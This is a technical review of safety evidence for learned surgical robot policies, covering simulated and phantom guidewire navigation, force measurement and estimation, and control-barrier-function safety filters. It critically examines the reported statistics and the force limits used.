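In simulation, the world model was clearly more successful but also applied more force. Its mean tip force was 0.15 newtons against 0.13, and its average peak force was also higher. Both differences were statistically significant. The paper does not investigate why, but a policy that gets further into narrow branches may touch the vessel wall more on the way. A developer who chose the policy with the better success rate would also have chosen the one with higher forces, and nothing in the reward favored lower forces.

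Robertshaw and colleagues consider the increase acceptable because the mean force is 10% of the 1.5-newton threshold. But peak force determines whether a vessel tears, and the average peak of 0.55 newtons is 37% of the threshold. Some of the 250 runs peaked above that average, and the standard deviation was 0.16 newtons. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 2.8% of the runs, or six of the 250, can have reached 1.5 newtons. The paper describes all recorded values as well below the threshold, which suggests that none did. If the 250 runs were independent, zero exceedances would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of reaching the threshold at 1.2%, but the limit would be 45% if each of the five patients counted as a single observation.

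If the peak forces follow a normal distribution, about one run in six exceeded the lower threshold of 0.70 newtons, as did about one in three runs into the right common carotid. Nobody has shown that this threshold, which comes from small arteries in the face, applies to the carotid, so the result does not mean that one patient in six would be injured. But Jackson and Fischer adopted 0.70 newtons as a threshold in their phantom experiment, while the world-model study, which they co-authored, uses only the higher figure. The "large margin" in this work depends almost entirely on that choice.

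The robot could push the wire at no more than 40 millimetres per second, yet the tip's top speed averaged about 79 millimetres per second with the world model and 82 with Soft Actor-Critic. When the tip moves faster than the end being pushed, friction has probably held it back and then released it, as happened in bench testing when a microcatheter stuck at a bend and shot forward.

### From simulation to phantom

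The phantom tests took place in a mock operating room at St Thomas' Hospital in London, where the robot steered real devices through a 3D-printed model and software tracked the guidewire by fluoroscopy. Overall success was higher than in simulation, at 68% for the world model. However, the phantom copied one of the ten training anatomies, whereas the simulated tests used patients not included in the policy's training, so the higher rate does not show that the policy performs better with physical devices. The team also allowed five minutes per run to compensate for the slower robot. With 25 runs per method, the difference between the world model's 68% and the comparison method's 60% was not statistically significant.

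Every force in the study comes from the simulator, and the phantom runs show only whether the wire reached its target. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate force from motor current. That would be easy to add, although shaft friction would distort the estimate.

Of the 18 failed runs, seven timed out and five ended in a wrong branch. In three, the device left the phantom through the opening where the ascending aorta begins, which in a patient leads to the heart. The success rate does not distinguish these runs from timeouts.

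A sharper comparison of simulator and phantom appears in *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, in which the same group trained five specialised policies and switched between them along the route. Here the team tested the policies in simulation and in a phantom of the same patient. The version trained only on that patient gave these results:

| Route | Success in simulation | Success in phantom |
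|---|---|---|
| Groin to right common carotid | 100% | 100% |
| Aorta to right internal carotid | 100% | 70% |
| Groin to left common carotid | 100% | 0% |
| Aorta to left internal carotid | 94% | 0% |

The team had set the left side as a "superhuman" task, because the catheter had a straight tip and the left carotid leaves the aorta at a sharp angle. In the phantom, an experienced neuroradiologist succeeded in two of ten attempts on the left and all ten on the right. In practice a doctor would choose a catheter with a shaped tip. The policies' failure on the left is therefore understandable, but their success there in simulation is concerning, because the simulator made a nearly impossible manoeuvre look routine. The team suspects that friction and device properties differed between the simulator and the phantom. Those properties also determine the contact force. If they are far enough off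 to turn a 0% success rate into 100%, the simulated forces could also be very wrong, in an unknown direction.

The robot also paused for half a second after each step to finish the movement and keep its motors from overheating. As a result, the journey to the right common carotid took about 250 seconds instead of 40. A faster robot that moves continuously might exert different forces, so a developer would have to repeat the measurements after speeding up the robot.

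Later work has removed one of these limitations. *Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation* (2026) reports the first autonomous navigation under fluoroscopy in a phantom of a stroke patient whose anatomy the policy had not seen. Some runs still failed by entering the wrong branch. In *Sample-Efficient Learning with Online Expert Correction for Autonomous Catheter Steering*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a silicone model of a kidney artery and had an expert specify the correct catheter pose at each fork. Their policy converged after 123 training episodes, few enough to run on a physical robot, which avoids some of the simulator's errors. *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* (2026) transfers a learned guidewire policy from simulation to a physical robot, where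 a separate module refines its movements under set constraints.

### Animal tissue and living animals

The best-documented test in animal tissue comes from *Learning-based autonomous vascular guidewire navigation without human demonstration* (Karstensen, Ritter and colleagues, 2022). The researchers scanned a pig's liver, built a simulation of its veins and trained a policy in the simulation to steer a guidewire. The policy reached the target in all 150 simulated runs. It then steered a real guidewire through the same liver, with water pumped through the veins to keep them open, and succeeded in nine of 30 attempts. The wire entered the wrong branch in ten attempts and became entangled in 11.

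Karstensen and colleagues attribute the wrong branches mainly to errors in aligning the soft organ with the coordinates that the policy had learned. They conclude that the entanglements occurred because the policy had not learned to recognise when the wire was stuck. This is relevant to the argument that a policy can do without a force sensor, because the liver policy also received the positions of points along the wire, including the last few, and did not learn from them to notice a snag and back off. Its reward depended only on time and arrival, and the team did not examine wall contact or force.

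The King's group cites this experiment as a precedent for transferring policies from its kind of simulation to animal tissue, but the success rate was only 30%, in the same specimen that the simulation copied. The newer policies do use a network with memory and training on varied anatomies, both of which Karstensen and colleagues recommended after the failure. It is unknown whether these would be enough in tissue, because neither King's study tested its policies beyond the simulator and the phantom.

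The closest work in living animals uses learning to interpret images but not to control the robot. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Robotic PCI*, tested a robot that guided a wire through the heart arteries of three pigs under a physician's supervision. Neural networks located the catheter and wire in the X-ray image, and hand-written rules then chose whether to advance, retreat, stop or rotate. Across 34 test episodes, between 84% and 96% of the commands were correct, depending on the situation.

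The worst results came when the wire had slipped into a small branch missing from the robot's map. The rules require retreat if the tip is more than 20 pixels from the nearest mapped vessel, but 13.3% of the commands in these episodes were unsafe, meaning likely to make the situation worse. Liu and colleagues stress that this figure measures departures from the physicians' reference action, not injuries. Still, the result shows a hazard that the King's simulations do not test in the same way. A force limit taken from a main artery may be too high for a side branch, and the robot may not detect which one it is in.

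There appears to be no published test of a learned guidewire policy in a living animal, and so no measurement of the forces such a policy applies to arteries with flowing blood. Two other projects come close. In *Towards autonomous robot-assisted transcatheter heart valve implantation*, an operator steered the robot remotely in three pig experiments, and the AI positioned the device only in a phantom. *Contrast-Free Autonomous Navigation of Untethered Endovascular Microrobots Using Single-Plane Fluoroscopy* (2026) describes a small robot that navigated autonomously in a live rat's main abdominal vein, but it was driven by external magnets and had no guidewire.

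### Who holds the switch

*Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, from the King's group, describes control without human intervention as incompatible with current ethical, legal and regulatory frameworks. The group expects the policy to assist with navigation while a clinician keeps the authority to decide and can stop it. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested this arrangement in a phantom, where the policy steered the guidewire only while the clinician held down a red button that served as a dead-man switch.

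A clinician who has to hold down a button to keep the motor running could prevent some of the failures seen in the phantoms, such as a wire heading for the heart, because they are visible on the X-ray. Excessive force is harder to catch because it shows only indirectly, when the wire bends or stops advancing. A jump at 80 millimetres per second also covers 2 centimetres in a quarter of a second. Letting go of the button stops the motor but doesn't remove the tension already stored in the wire.

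The US government is funding a more ambitious version through ARPA-H, its agency for high-risk health research, which pays teams to build robots that perform part or all of a thrombectomy independently. MedTech Dive reports awards of up to $175.3 million over five years, to recipients including Siemens Healthineers, the MIT spin-out Magnendo and the University of California, San Diego. According to ARPA-H's *AIR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the robot should position and manipulate the guidewire without human assistance, in vessels down to about 2 millimetres wide. The agency also plans to give all teams common digital templates for their test models, so that results from different robots are easier to compare.

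## Policies that measure or estimate force: tissue retraction, grasping and ultrasound

The thrombectomy policies steered without force readings, but a robot can enforce a force limit during a procedure only if it has a measurement or estimate of the force. Researchers have tried to measure or estimate force in tissue retraction, grasping and ultrasound scanning.

### Force as an input to a retraction policy

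In tissue retraction, an instrument grasps a flap of tissue and lifts it to uncover the area underneath. Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, trained two policies for this task by imitation learning from 60 demonstrations. They used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform built from retired first-generation da Vinci robots. Only one of the policies received force measurements.

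A six-axis sensor under the board that held the tissue recorded force and torque in three directions. The tissue was represented by two silicone samples, with stiffnesses of 55 and 151 kilopascals, and the policies were trained without one of them. Each policy made 50 attempts on each sample. An attempt succeeded if the policy uncovered the area, kept the flap lifted until the end and did not damage the sample by pulling too hard.

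| | With force input | Without force input |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar sample | 76% | 26% |
| Success, new sample | 70% | 20% |
| Mean force, familiar sample | 0.29 N | 0.47 N |
| Mean force, new sample | 0.40 N | 0.84 N |
| Peak force, familiar sample | 6.65 N | 7.08 N |
| Peak force, new sample | 7.62 N | 8.68 N |

A gap of 50 percentage points over 50 attempts is far too large to be due to chance, so force information helped the policy do the task. It also limited the increase in mean force on the new material sample, which was 38% with force input and 79% without it.

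The evidence that force input makes the policy safer is much weaker. Force input cut mean force by 38% on the familiar sample and 52% on the new one, but it cut peak force, which is what tears tissue, by only 6% and 12%. This is unsurprising because imitation learning teaches a policy which actions accompanied which force readings in the demonstrations, and does not teach it to stop at a particular force. The team also smoothed the force data with an averaging window to reduce noise, which makes a short, hard pull look milder than it was.

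A surgeon cannot put a force sensor under a patient's organ, but Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that commercial robots with force feedback, such as the da Vinci 5, could supply the force data. A sensor in an instrument also picks up forces from the instrument's own mechanism, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with data from that sensor.

### Grip force from a model of the instrument

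Da Vinci instruments close their jaws with cables that run down the shaft from motors outside the body. Friction and cable stretch separate what the motors do from what the jaws do. In *Hybrid Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Sensorless, High-Precision Force Regulation*, Fazzari, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) modelled this chain for a da Vinci Xi instrument, treating each of its two cables as a stiff spring. The stretch of cable i is

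Δℓᵢ = r_s θᵢ/τ − r_p θ_g,

where θᵢ is the motor's angle, τ the gearbox ratio, θ_g the jaw angle, and r_s and r_p the radii of the motor's spool and the jaw's pulley. Multiplying the stretch by the cable's stiffness gives its tension Fᵢ. The grip force at the tip, a distance r_tip from the joint, is then

F_g = r_p (F₁ + F₂) / (2 r_tip).

The policy sets the voltages of both motors 1,000 times a second. Its task was to hold the grip at 12.57 newtons, enough to secure a surgical needle, while the jaw followed a smooth, wavelike motion. Reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable and often lost the grip, so the team trained the policy in three stages:

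1. An optimiser with full access to the model tried many voltage sequences for the next five milliseconds, applied the first step of the best one and started again. This produced about 1,000 expert runs, or three million steps.
2. Offline reinforcement learning fitted a policy to those recordings without letting it try actions of its own.
3. Online reinforcement learning let the policy act for 200,000 steps and improve in situations that the recordings did not cover.

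In simulation, the grip force deviated from the target by 1.16% on average and by 0.37 newtons at most. On the physical instrument, across ten motions repeated five times each, the average error was 3.84% and the worst was 5.67%, or about 0.5 and 0.7 newtons at the target force. The team then adjusted the model's friction and cable stiffness by hand and trained the policy further, which lowered the average error to 3.24% and the worst to 5.08%.

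The hardware figures reflect how steady the grip was more than how strong it was. Fazzari and colleagues inferred the grip force from the pull needed to make a gripped Mylar sheet slip, and divided the error by the average measured force, not by the target. A grip that was always 1 newton too strong could therefore still score well. The model also assumes rigid contact, which is reasonable for a needle or a plastic sheet, but soft tissue deforms between the jaws, and the team did not test any.

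One of the policy's inputs is the difference between the actual and the desired grip force. The simulator provides this value exactly, but the real instrument has no sensor at the jaw, so there the value presumably has to come from the model. If friction changed as a cable wore, the estimate would drift and the policy would act on it, and no independent reading would reveal the error. Fazzari and colleagues leave such long-term changes to future work.

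The reward also penalises grips that are too strong and too weak equally. Both errors matter with a needle, since a weak grip drops it. For tissue, a developer would want to penalise excess force more, or forbid it.

### A force constraint in ultrasound training

An ultrasound probe has to press on the body to produce a clear image. *ForceU-VLA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly 3 to 8 newtons as the range for stable contact with soft tissue. Its imitation-learned scanning policy takes measured force as an input and gives it more weight as contact becomes firmer. Like the retraction policy, it has no built-in force limit.

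In *Safe Learning by Constraint-Aware Policy Optimization for Robotic Ultrasound Imaging*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) scanned a phantom of a human back with a deformed spine. The images became clearer as they raised the force from 0.5 to 5 newtons, so in reinforcement learning, rewarding image quality also rewards pressing harder. Their policy receives the ultrasound image and chooses a contact force. A conventional controller then tries to maintain that force, using a six-axis sensor between the probe and the robot arm. The cost at each step is 1 − P, where P is the confidence with which a neural network locates the bony ridge of a vertebra in the image.

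Training looks for policy parameters θ that minimise the expected total cost, subject to

J_C(θ) ≤ d,

where J_C is the expected total of a second cost, related to force, and d is its permitted maximum. Calculating J_C for every possible update would be impractical. The algorithm therefore replaces it with a straight-line approximation around the current parameters θₙ:

J_C(θₙ) + pᵀ(θ − θₙ) ≤ d,

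where p is the gradient of J_C, which gives the direction and rate of its increase. To keep updates inside this boundary, the algorithm adds a logarithmic barrier to the training objective:

−μ log[d − J_C(θₙ) − pᵀ(θ − θₙ)].

The term in brackets is the room left before the boundary. As it shrinks to zero, the barrier grows without limit, so an update is penalized more heavily the closer it comes to the boundary. The positive number μ sets how early the barrier takes effect. Another rule keeps each new policy close to the previous one, where the approximation is most accurate.

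However, the constraint applies to an expected value, so many gentle presses can offset a rare press well above the limit. The algorithm also estimates its gradients from only five runs per update, so the boundary can shift by chance.

Duan and colleagues set the force limit at 10 newtons and trained at six places on the phantom's back, starting from 0.5 newtons. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded the limit "in some cases" during training, while the constrained version stayed below it. The team then combined the learned forces into a profile for the whole back and scanned it, producing images comparable to those from the unconstrained policy. They plotted force curves for both training and the final scans but did not report the number of violations. With up to 100 updates of five runs at each of six places, each method could have had as many as 3,000 runs, enough to provide some evidence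 about rare violations, though only on this phantom.

Since the policy outputs a target force, a developer could also cap that target at 10 newtons with one line of code. The cap would apply at every step, whereas the constraint influences which target forces the policy learns to output. Neither guarantees that the force on the body stays within the limit, because the controller needs time to react when the body moves. The phantom's stiffness was 195 newtons per metre, so a back that rose 10 millimetres under a stationary probe would add about 2 newtons.

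### Sensor, motors or camera

Most studies of force measurement report a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. In *Shaft-integrated Force Sensing with Transformer-based Dynamics Compensation for Telesurgery*, Yang, Boone and colleagues (2026) fitted a commercial sensor into the shaft of da Vinci forceps, near the tip, and compared it with an estimate from the same robot's motors. Such an estimate takes the measured motor torque and subtracts the torque the motors would need to make the same movement without contact, which leaves the part due to contact.

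In *An Effectiveness Study Across Baseline and Learning-based Force Estimation Methods*, Yang, Acar and colleagues (2024) tested motor-based force estimates on two generations of the research kit. In *Object-Centered Reconstruction for Vision-Based 3D Force Estimation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a stereo endoscope instead. Their software reconstructs the tissue surface in 3D, tracks 256 points on it and infers the force from how they move.

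| Source of the force reading | Root-mean-square error | Delay | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor in the shaft, Yang, Boone and colleagues | 0.08 to 0.20 N on a test bench | 2 ms to compute, plus smoothing | Cable forces overload the sensor |
| Motors of the same robot, Yang, Boone and colleagues | 0.23 to 0.35 N on the bench, up to 0.84 N in new arm positions | 2 ms to compute | Friction, unfamiliar arm positions |
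| Motors, Yang, Acar and colleagues | 0.96 N on the older kit, 2.16 N on the newer | About 75 ms of smoothing on the newer kit | Noise, poor compensation for the arm's weight |
| Stereo camera, Zhang and colleagues | 0.77 N on a rubber glove, 1.30 N on ex vivo pig colon | About 1 second | Hidden tissue, reflections, changed stiffness |

The errors from 2024 and 2026 are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 tests covered force ranges of 20 to 56 newtons, compared with 6 to 9 newtons on the bench in 2026. But the 2026 comparison used one robot and one set of forces, and the shaft sensor was more accurate in every direction. Its advantage grew when a person steered the robot with the arm in positions not included in training, where its error stayed at or below 0.33 newtons.

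But the shaft sensor is usable only up to about 6 newtons at the tip, because a push at the tip of the long jaw makes the cables pull much harder inside the shaft, and the sensor measures both forces. Suturing can take more than 10 newtons, so Yang, Boone and colleagues consider the motor estimate more practical for such tasks, despite its larger error.

Its delay is also longer than the computing time alone, because the output was smoothed with a filter that takes the median of 71 readings, spanning 0.71 seconds centred on the moment being estimated. A robot in use would have to wait about 0.35 seconds for the later readings, or go without the filter and accept more noise than the published error reflects.

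Cameras need no change to the instrument, which makes them attractive for older robots. But Zhang and colleagues' software processed about one image a second, while an endoscope typically supplies 30. They trained and tested it on two pieces of a single section of colon, and note that thicker or stiffer tissue would deform differently under the same force. The estimated force rose as the surgeon pulled in video of a human operation, but there was no sensor to check the values against.

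Even a well-placed sensor can have a constant offset. *Contact-Aware Impedance Controller for Robot-Assisted Ultrasound Imaging* (Arefin and Tiryaki, 2026) uses the ultrasound image to detect when the probe isn't touching anything, so that the robot can reset its force sensor to zero. The controller also tracks where along the curved probe contact occurs. On an agar phantom, it reduced the maximum force from 31.56 to 20.09 newtons, which is still twice the limit that Duan and colleagues set.

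### The margin for error and delay

Suppose that a tissue has a force limit of 1.0 newton and that the robot's estimate can be wrong by up to 0.2 newtons. A reading of 0.8 may then mean a true force of 1.0, so the controller has to act at 0.8. It has to act earlier still if the force keeps rising before the robot responds:

F_act = F_limit − e − k v t.

Here e is the largest estimation error, k the stiffness of the tissue, v the speed at which instrument and tissue approach each other, and t the total delay. Duan and colleagues' phantom has a stiffness of 195 newtons per metre, so an instrument pressing into it at 10 millimetres per second raises the force by 1.95 newtons per second. If smoothing takes 75 milliseconds and the arm takes 85 to begin responding, as it did in the rabbit experiment, the force rises by 0.31 newtons during the delay. The controller must therefore act at 0.49 newtons,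 about half the limit.

At the rabbit robot's maximum speed of 50 millimetres per second, the arm's delay alone would add 0.83 newtons of force, more than the remaining 0.8, so the robot would have to slow down before it touched the tissue. With the camera's one-second delay, even 10 millimetres per second is far too fast.

A developer also cannot use a published root-mean-square error as e, because it is not a maximum. The shaft sensor's root-mean-square error along the instrument's axis was 0.20 newtons. If its errors are normally distributed around zero, the true force is more than 0.2 newtons above the estimate in about 16% of readings. A margin of 0.62 newtons would reduce that to one reading in 1,000. With another 0.31 newtons for delay, the controller would have to act at 0.07 newtons, almost as soon as the instrument touched anything. Even that margin may be too small, because the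 shaft sensor's estimates were worse at high forces, where the limit matters.

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such a margin on a phantom in *Contact-Adaptive Robotic Ultrasound Probe Control for Tissue Exploration and Continuous Task-Relevant Visualization*. Their controller is programmed, not learned, but a separate safety supervisor monitors the measured force and could work with either kind. It blocks commands that would increase the force once it passes 4.5 newtons, and pulls the probe back at 5 newtons. The team used a syringe to raise the surface under the probe within a few seconds, faster than they would expect a real organ to move. When the probe was set to hold 4.0 newtons, four of five injections pushed the force above 5 newtons for between 0.12 and 1.19 seconds. At every lower setting, the force stayed below 4.5 newtons. The supervisor worked as designed each time, but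 a developer whose force limit was 5 newtons would have to trigger the retreat earlier or set the probe to hold a lower force.

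## Safety filters that correct a surgical policy's actions

The supervisor in Jeong and colleagues' ultrasound experiment blocked a movement only when the force was already close to the limit. A filter built on a control barrier function acts earlier, slowing the instrument gradually as it nears a limit. It can work with any policy because all it needs from the policy is the proposed action. But it also needs a model to predict the effect of that action, and most of its weaknesses come from that model.

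### The barrier condition

A control barrier function, written h, is positive while the robot's state is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. Even if the policy always pushes as fast as the filter permits, h decays as e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

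Suppose that tissue acts as a spring of stiffness k = 0.2 newtons per millimetre and that the force limit is 1.0 newton. At an indentation of x millimetres the force is 0.2x, so h = 1.0 − 0.2x. An instrument pressing in at v millimetres per second lowers h by 0.2v every second. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes

0.2v ≤ 2(1.0 − 0.2x), or v ≤ 10 − 2x.

At 3 millimetres the force is 0.6 newtons and the filter allows up to 4 millimetres per second. If the policy commands 10 millimetres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 4, but it doesn't change a command of 3 or a retreat. At 5 millimetres the force reaches 1.0 newton and the permitted speed is zero.

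Now suppose the true stiffness is 0.3 newtons per millimetre. The filter still calculates with 0.2, so it stops the instrument only at 5 millimetres, where the true force is 1.5 newtons. The force passed the limit at 3.3 millimetres, where the filter still allowed the instrument to move at 3.3 millimetres per second. The software behaved as its designers had proved it would, but their proof assumed softer tissue, so its guarantee did not apply here.

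### Barriers on force in practice

A force sensor makes the filter less dependent on the stiffness estimate. *Haptic Shared Control Framework with Interaction Force Constraint* (Qin, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines h as the force limit minus the measured force, and its filter uses the stiffness only to predict how fast the force will rise. With the wrong stiffness from the example, such a filter would let the force approach the limit 1.5 times as fast as intended but would still stop the instrument at 1.0 newton, assuming the sensor has no error or delay.

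Qin and colleagues designed their filter for peeling membranes from the retina, where forces are typically around 20 millinewtons and most surgeons cannot feel them. A person steers the robot remotely, and optical fibres in the forceps measure the force. The team first simulated contact with a spring and set a limit of 20 newtons. Two conventional force controllers overshot the limit unless they took over early, at 18.5 and 16.9 newtons. The barrier controller did not need to take over early, but the simulated tissue was a perfect spring. In a physical test, a non-expert used the robot to peel tape off a foam block, and the filter significantly reduced the rate of force violations.

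A filter whose barrier uses only measured force does not limit the instrument's speed before contact, because the force in the air is zero at any speed and dh/dt is therefore zero. At the rabbit robot's top speed and with its delay, the force on the stiffer tissue in the spring example would reach about 1.3 newtons before the arm responded.

Writing the barrier in terms of position closes this gap, because the filter then also slows the instrument as it approaches the surface. In *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues divided a force limit by a known stiffness to get the deepest permitted indentation. They tested the filter on an air-driven soft arm that pressed against a flexible plastic plate. The arm followed a programmed motion instead of a learned policy.

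Without the filter, the arm exceeded the force limit by 21%. With two less cautious settings, the peak force stayed 9% and 17% below the limit. With the most cautious setting, the arm never touched the plate, so that setting would be useless for a task that requires contact.

The team had measured the plate's stiffness and position beforehand, which made the conditions favourable. With very permissive settings, the arm could still exceed the limit, probably because it left the safe region before the next control calculation. The filter also protected only against force at the tip, and in some tests other parts of the arm touched the plate.

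### How the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy framework works

*SSP* (Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy; Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete filter for learned surgical policies. The filter runs on the da Vinci Research Kit and in a simulator of that robot. The policy proposes a velocity for the instrument, and the filter corrects it in four steps, the first two before the robot starts work.

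1. **Learn how the instrument moves.** The team fitted a neural ordinary differential equation, a neural network that returns the rate at which a state changes instead of the next state. It has the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, where s is the instrument's position and orientation, a is the commanded velocity, and the network supplies f and g. The training data were 100 demonstrations per task. Training adjusted the network until its predictions over ten time steps matched the recorded motion.
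2. **Estimate the model's error.** The team recorded the largest error in the predicted rate of change, E₁, and the largest error in the predicted next state, E₂.
3. **Tighten the barrier condition.** The filter requires ∇h·(f + ga) − |∇h|E₁ ≥ −αh, where ∇h describes how h changes with the state. The condition must hold for every state within E₂ of the measured one. This is a robust control barrier function: it assumes that both errors take their worst values, which keeps the instrument further from the edge.
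4. **Change the action as little as possible.** At each time step, an optimiser finds the action a that minimises ‖a − a_policy‖² while satisfying the tightened condition. Since a enters the condition linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

The filter applies the condition to two constraints at once. The spatial constraint keeps the instrument out of a no-go zone. For a sphere of radius r around a point c, the barrier is h = ‖x − c‖² − r², where x is the instrument's position. The behavioural constraint keeps the instrument within a distance of 0.5 of the nearest demonstrated state, because the learned model is unreliable elsewhere. If this distance is calculated with positions in metres, as the reported path lengths suggest, the constraint is very loose, because the straight path in the team's tests was only 0.35 metres long.

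Neither constraint limits force. The learned model describes only the instrument's motion, not how tissue responds, so the filter can keep forceps away from a blood vessel but cannot limit how hard they pull on tissue they are meant to hold. Adding a force limit would require the tissue's stiffness and either a force reading or the position of the tissue's surface, which are much harder to learn from recordings of the instrument's motion.

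The no-go zones were also fixed shapes that Hu and colleagues placed in the workspace, and they leave detecting the zones from images to future work. In eye surgery, *A Shared Control Architecture for Vitreoretinal Surgery with Safety Guarantee*, by Piccinelli, Vesentini and colleagues, combines barrier functions with live imaging. An optical sensor inside the instrument maps the retina in 3D as the surgeon works, and the filter keeps the tip in a safe zone above it.

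Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe under their filter. The proof does not show how good the policy's own choices are. Its weak step is the assumption that the model's error never exceeds E₁ as long as the robot stays near the demonstrations. E₁ is the largest error that the team observed, and a later movement can produce a larger one.

The proof also requires that a permissible action always exists. If the two constraints conflict, the optimiser has no solution, and the developer has to decide in advance what the robot should do. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, likewise note that barrier filters in general can intervene directly only when their assumptions about the model and feasibility hold.

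### Collisions with and without the filter

The team tested the filter in simulation on four tasks: reaching a needle, picking it up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. Each task had a cylindrical or spherical no-go zone in the way. One policy was trained by reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations. Another was a diffusion policy, a network trained by imitation learning that starts from a random action and removes noise from it step by step. The team ran each combination 60 times. A run counted as a clean success if it completed the task without touching the zone.

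| Task and zone | RL policy: collisions, without → with filter | RL policy: clean success | Diffusion policy: collisions, without → with filter | Diffusion policy: clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle, cylinder | 50% → 0% | 50% → 100% | 58% → 12% | 42% → 50% |
| Reach needle, sphere | 70% → 0% | 30% → 100% | 82% → 7% | 18% → 45% |
| Pick needle, cylinder | 98% → 0% | 0% → 87% | 100% → 5% | 0% → 12% |
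| Pick needle, sphere | 98% → 0% | 0% → 62% | 97% → 2% | 3% → 12% |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | 72% → 0% | 12% → 68% | 75% → 18% | 13% → 20% |
| Retrieve gauze, sphere | 50% → 0% | 40% → 82% | 83% → 2% | 7% → 28% |
| Move block, cylinder | 57% → 0% | 32% → 65% | 100% → 10% | 0% → 65% |
| Move block, sphere | 58% → 0% | 27% → 55% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 97% |

With the reinforcement learning policy, the filter prevented every collision in 480 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate would be about 0.6%, though only for these tasks and zones. With the diffusion policy, collisions remained in seven of the eight settings. The theorem rules out collisions when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in those runs. The model's error may have exceeded its estimated bound, the instrument may have moved too far between two calculations,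 or there may have been no action that satisfied both constraints.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. In all eight settings with the diffusion policy, the model's largest error was higher with the filter than without it, in one case 11 times as high. A detour around a no-go zone takes the instrument away from the demonstrated paths and into areas where the model has less data. The model therefore tends to be least accurate during these detours, when the filter most depends on it.

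Hu and colleagues also average the smallest value of h from each run, and they interpret the positive averages as confirmation that the filtered robot stayed within its boundaries. But the average was also positive when the diffusion policy retrieved gauze around the cylinder, although 18% of those runs ended in a collision. Averaging the smallest values of h hides rare violations, just as averaging peak forces does.

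How much the filter reduces task success depends heavily on the policy. When collisions do not count as failures, the unfiltered reinforcement learning policy picked up the needle in 94% of runs. With the filter, it picked up the needle without a collision in 87% of runs around the cylinder and 62% around the sphere. The diffusion policy fell from 99% to 12% with either shape. Few of those failures were collisions, so the robot mostly avoided the zone and then failed to pick up the needle, probably because the filter pushed it into positions that no demonstration covered, where imitation-learned policies are brittle.

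On the physical robot, the team placed a virtual forbidden zone, either a sphere or a cylinder, between the instrument and its target. The reinforcement learning policy entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. With only ten filtered trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 26%. In a separate demonstration on a lung phantom, a programmed path follower steered around a spherical zone while cutting out a mock tumour, then returned to its path.

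In a test on a straight path, raising α from 5 to 25 cut the average distance that the robot kept from the zone from 99 to 48 millimetres. A high α lets the robot work closer to a vessel but leaves it less room to correct for delay or an error in the model. A low α can stop the robot from finishing the task.

### Correcting actions during training

A filter that runs in the operating room doesn't change the policy itself. An older approach uses corrections to train the policy. *Learn From Safe Experience* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, called safe experience reshaping. The method first learns the geometry of the constraint. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the method projects that action onto the plane tangent to the constraint's surface. For example, if the policy proposes moving at 4 millimetres per second into a surface and 3 millimetres per second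 along it, only the motion along the surface remains. The policy then trains on these corrected actions.

The method violated constraints less often and completed tasks more often than five other reinforcement learning methods in two-dimensional cutting tasks and a three-dimensional debridement task (removing damaged tissue). Some of those five methods used reward penalties, like the force penalty in the thrombectomy work.

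Projection onto a tangent is exact only for very small movements. A tangential step from the outside of a rounded obstacle leads safely away from its surface, but one from the inside wall of a vessel leads into the wall. A 1-millimetre tangential step from the wall of an artery with a 2-millimetre radius ends 0.24 millimetres beyond the wall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two places where a developer can put the correction. If it is part of the training environment, the policy can learn to propose unsafe actions and rely on the environment to fix them, so removing the correction after training would be dangerous. If it is part of the policy, the trained policy's final output is always a corrected action. In both designs, safety in use depends on keeping the correction and the model it uses in place.

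Zhang and colleagues built the constraint into the training objective for an instrument that a surgeon and a robot push at the same time. In simulation, their constrained policy stayed farther from a rigid obstacle than policies trained with penalties, and it had no collisions when they moved it to a new geometry. They describe these results as empirical, not as a guarantee, and suggest adding a filter. Filtering would be harder here than on an autonomous robot because the filter would have to predict the combined effect of the surgeon's and the robot's forces.

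### A separate predictive module for guidewires

*Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* splits control of the guidewire between a reinforcement learning policy and a model predictive controller. The policy uses the image to propose how fast to push and rotate the guidewire. The controller plans several steps ahead but carries out only the first. It stays close to the policy's proposal while enforcing speed limits, a maximum ratio of rotation to advance, and a maximum distance between the tip and the centreline of the vessel.

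In simulation, the combination reached three branches of the aorta in 96% to 98% of runs, compared with 90% to 94% for the same type of policy alone, and took fewer steps. In a silicone phantom with warm circulating fluid, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and never crossed the vessel boundary. Having no crossings in 20 trials is consistent with a crossing rate of up to 14%.

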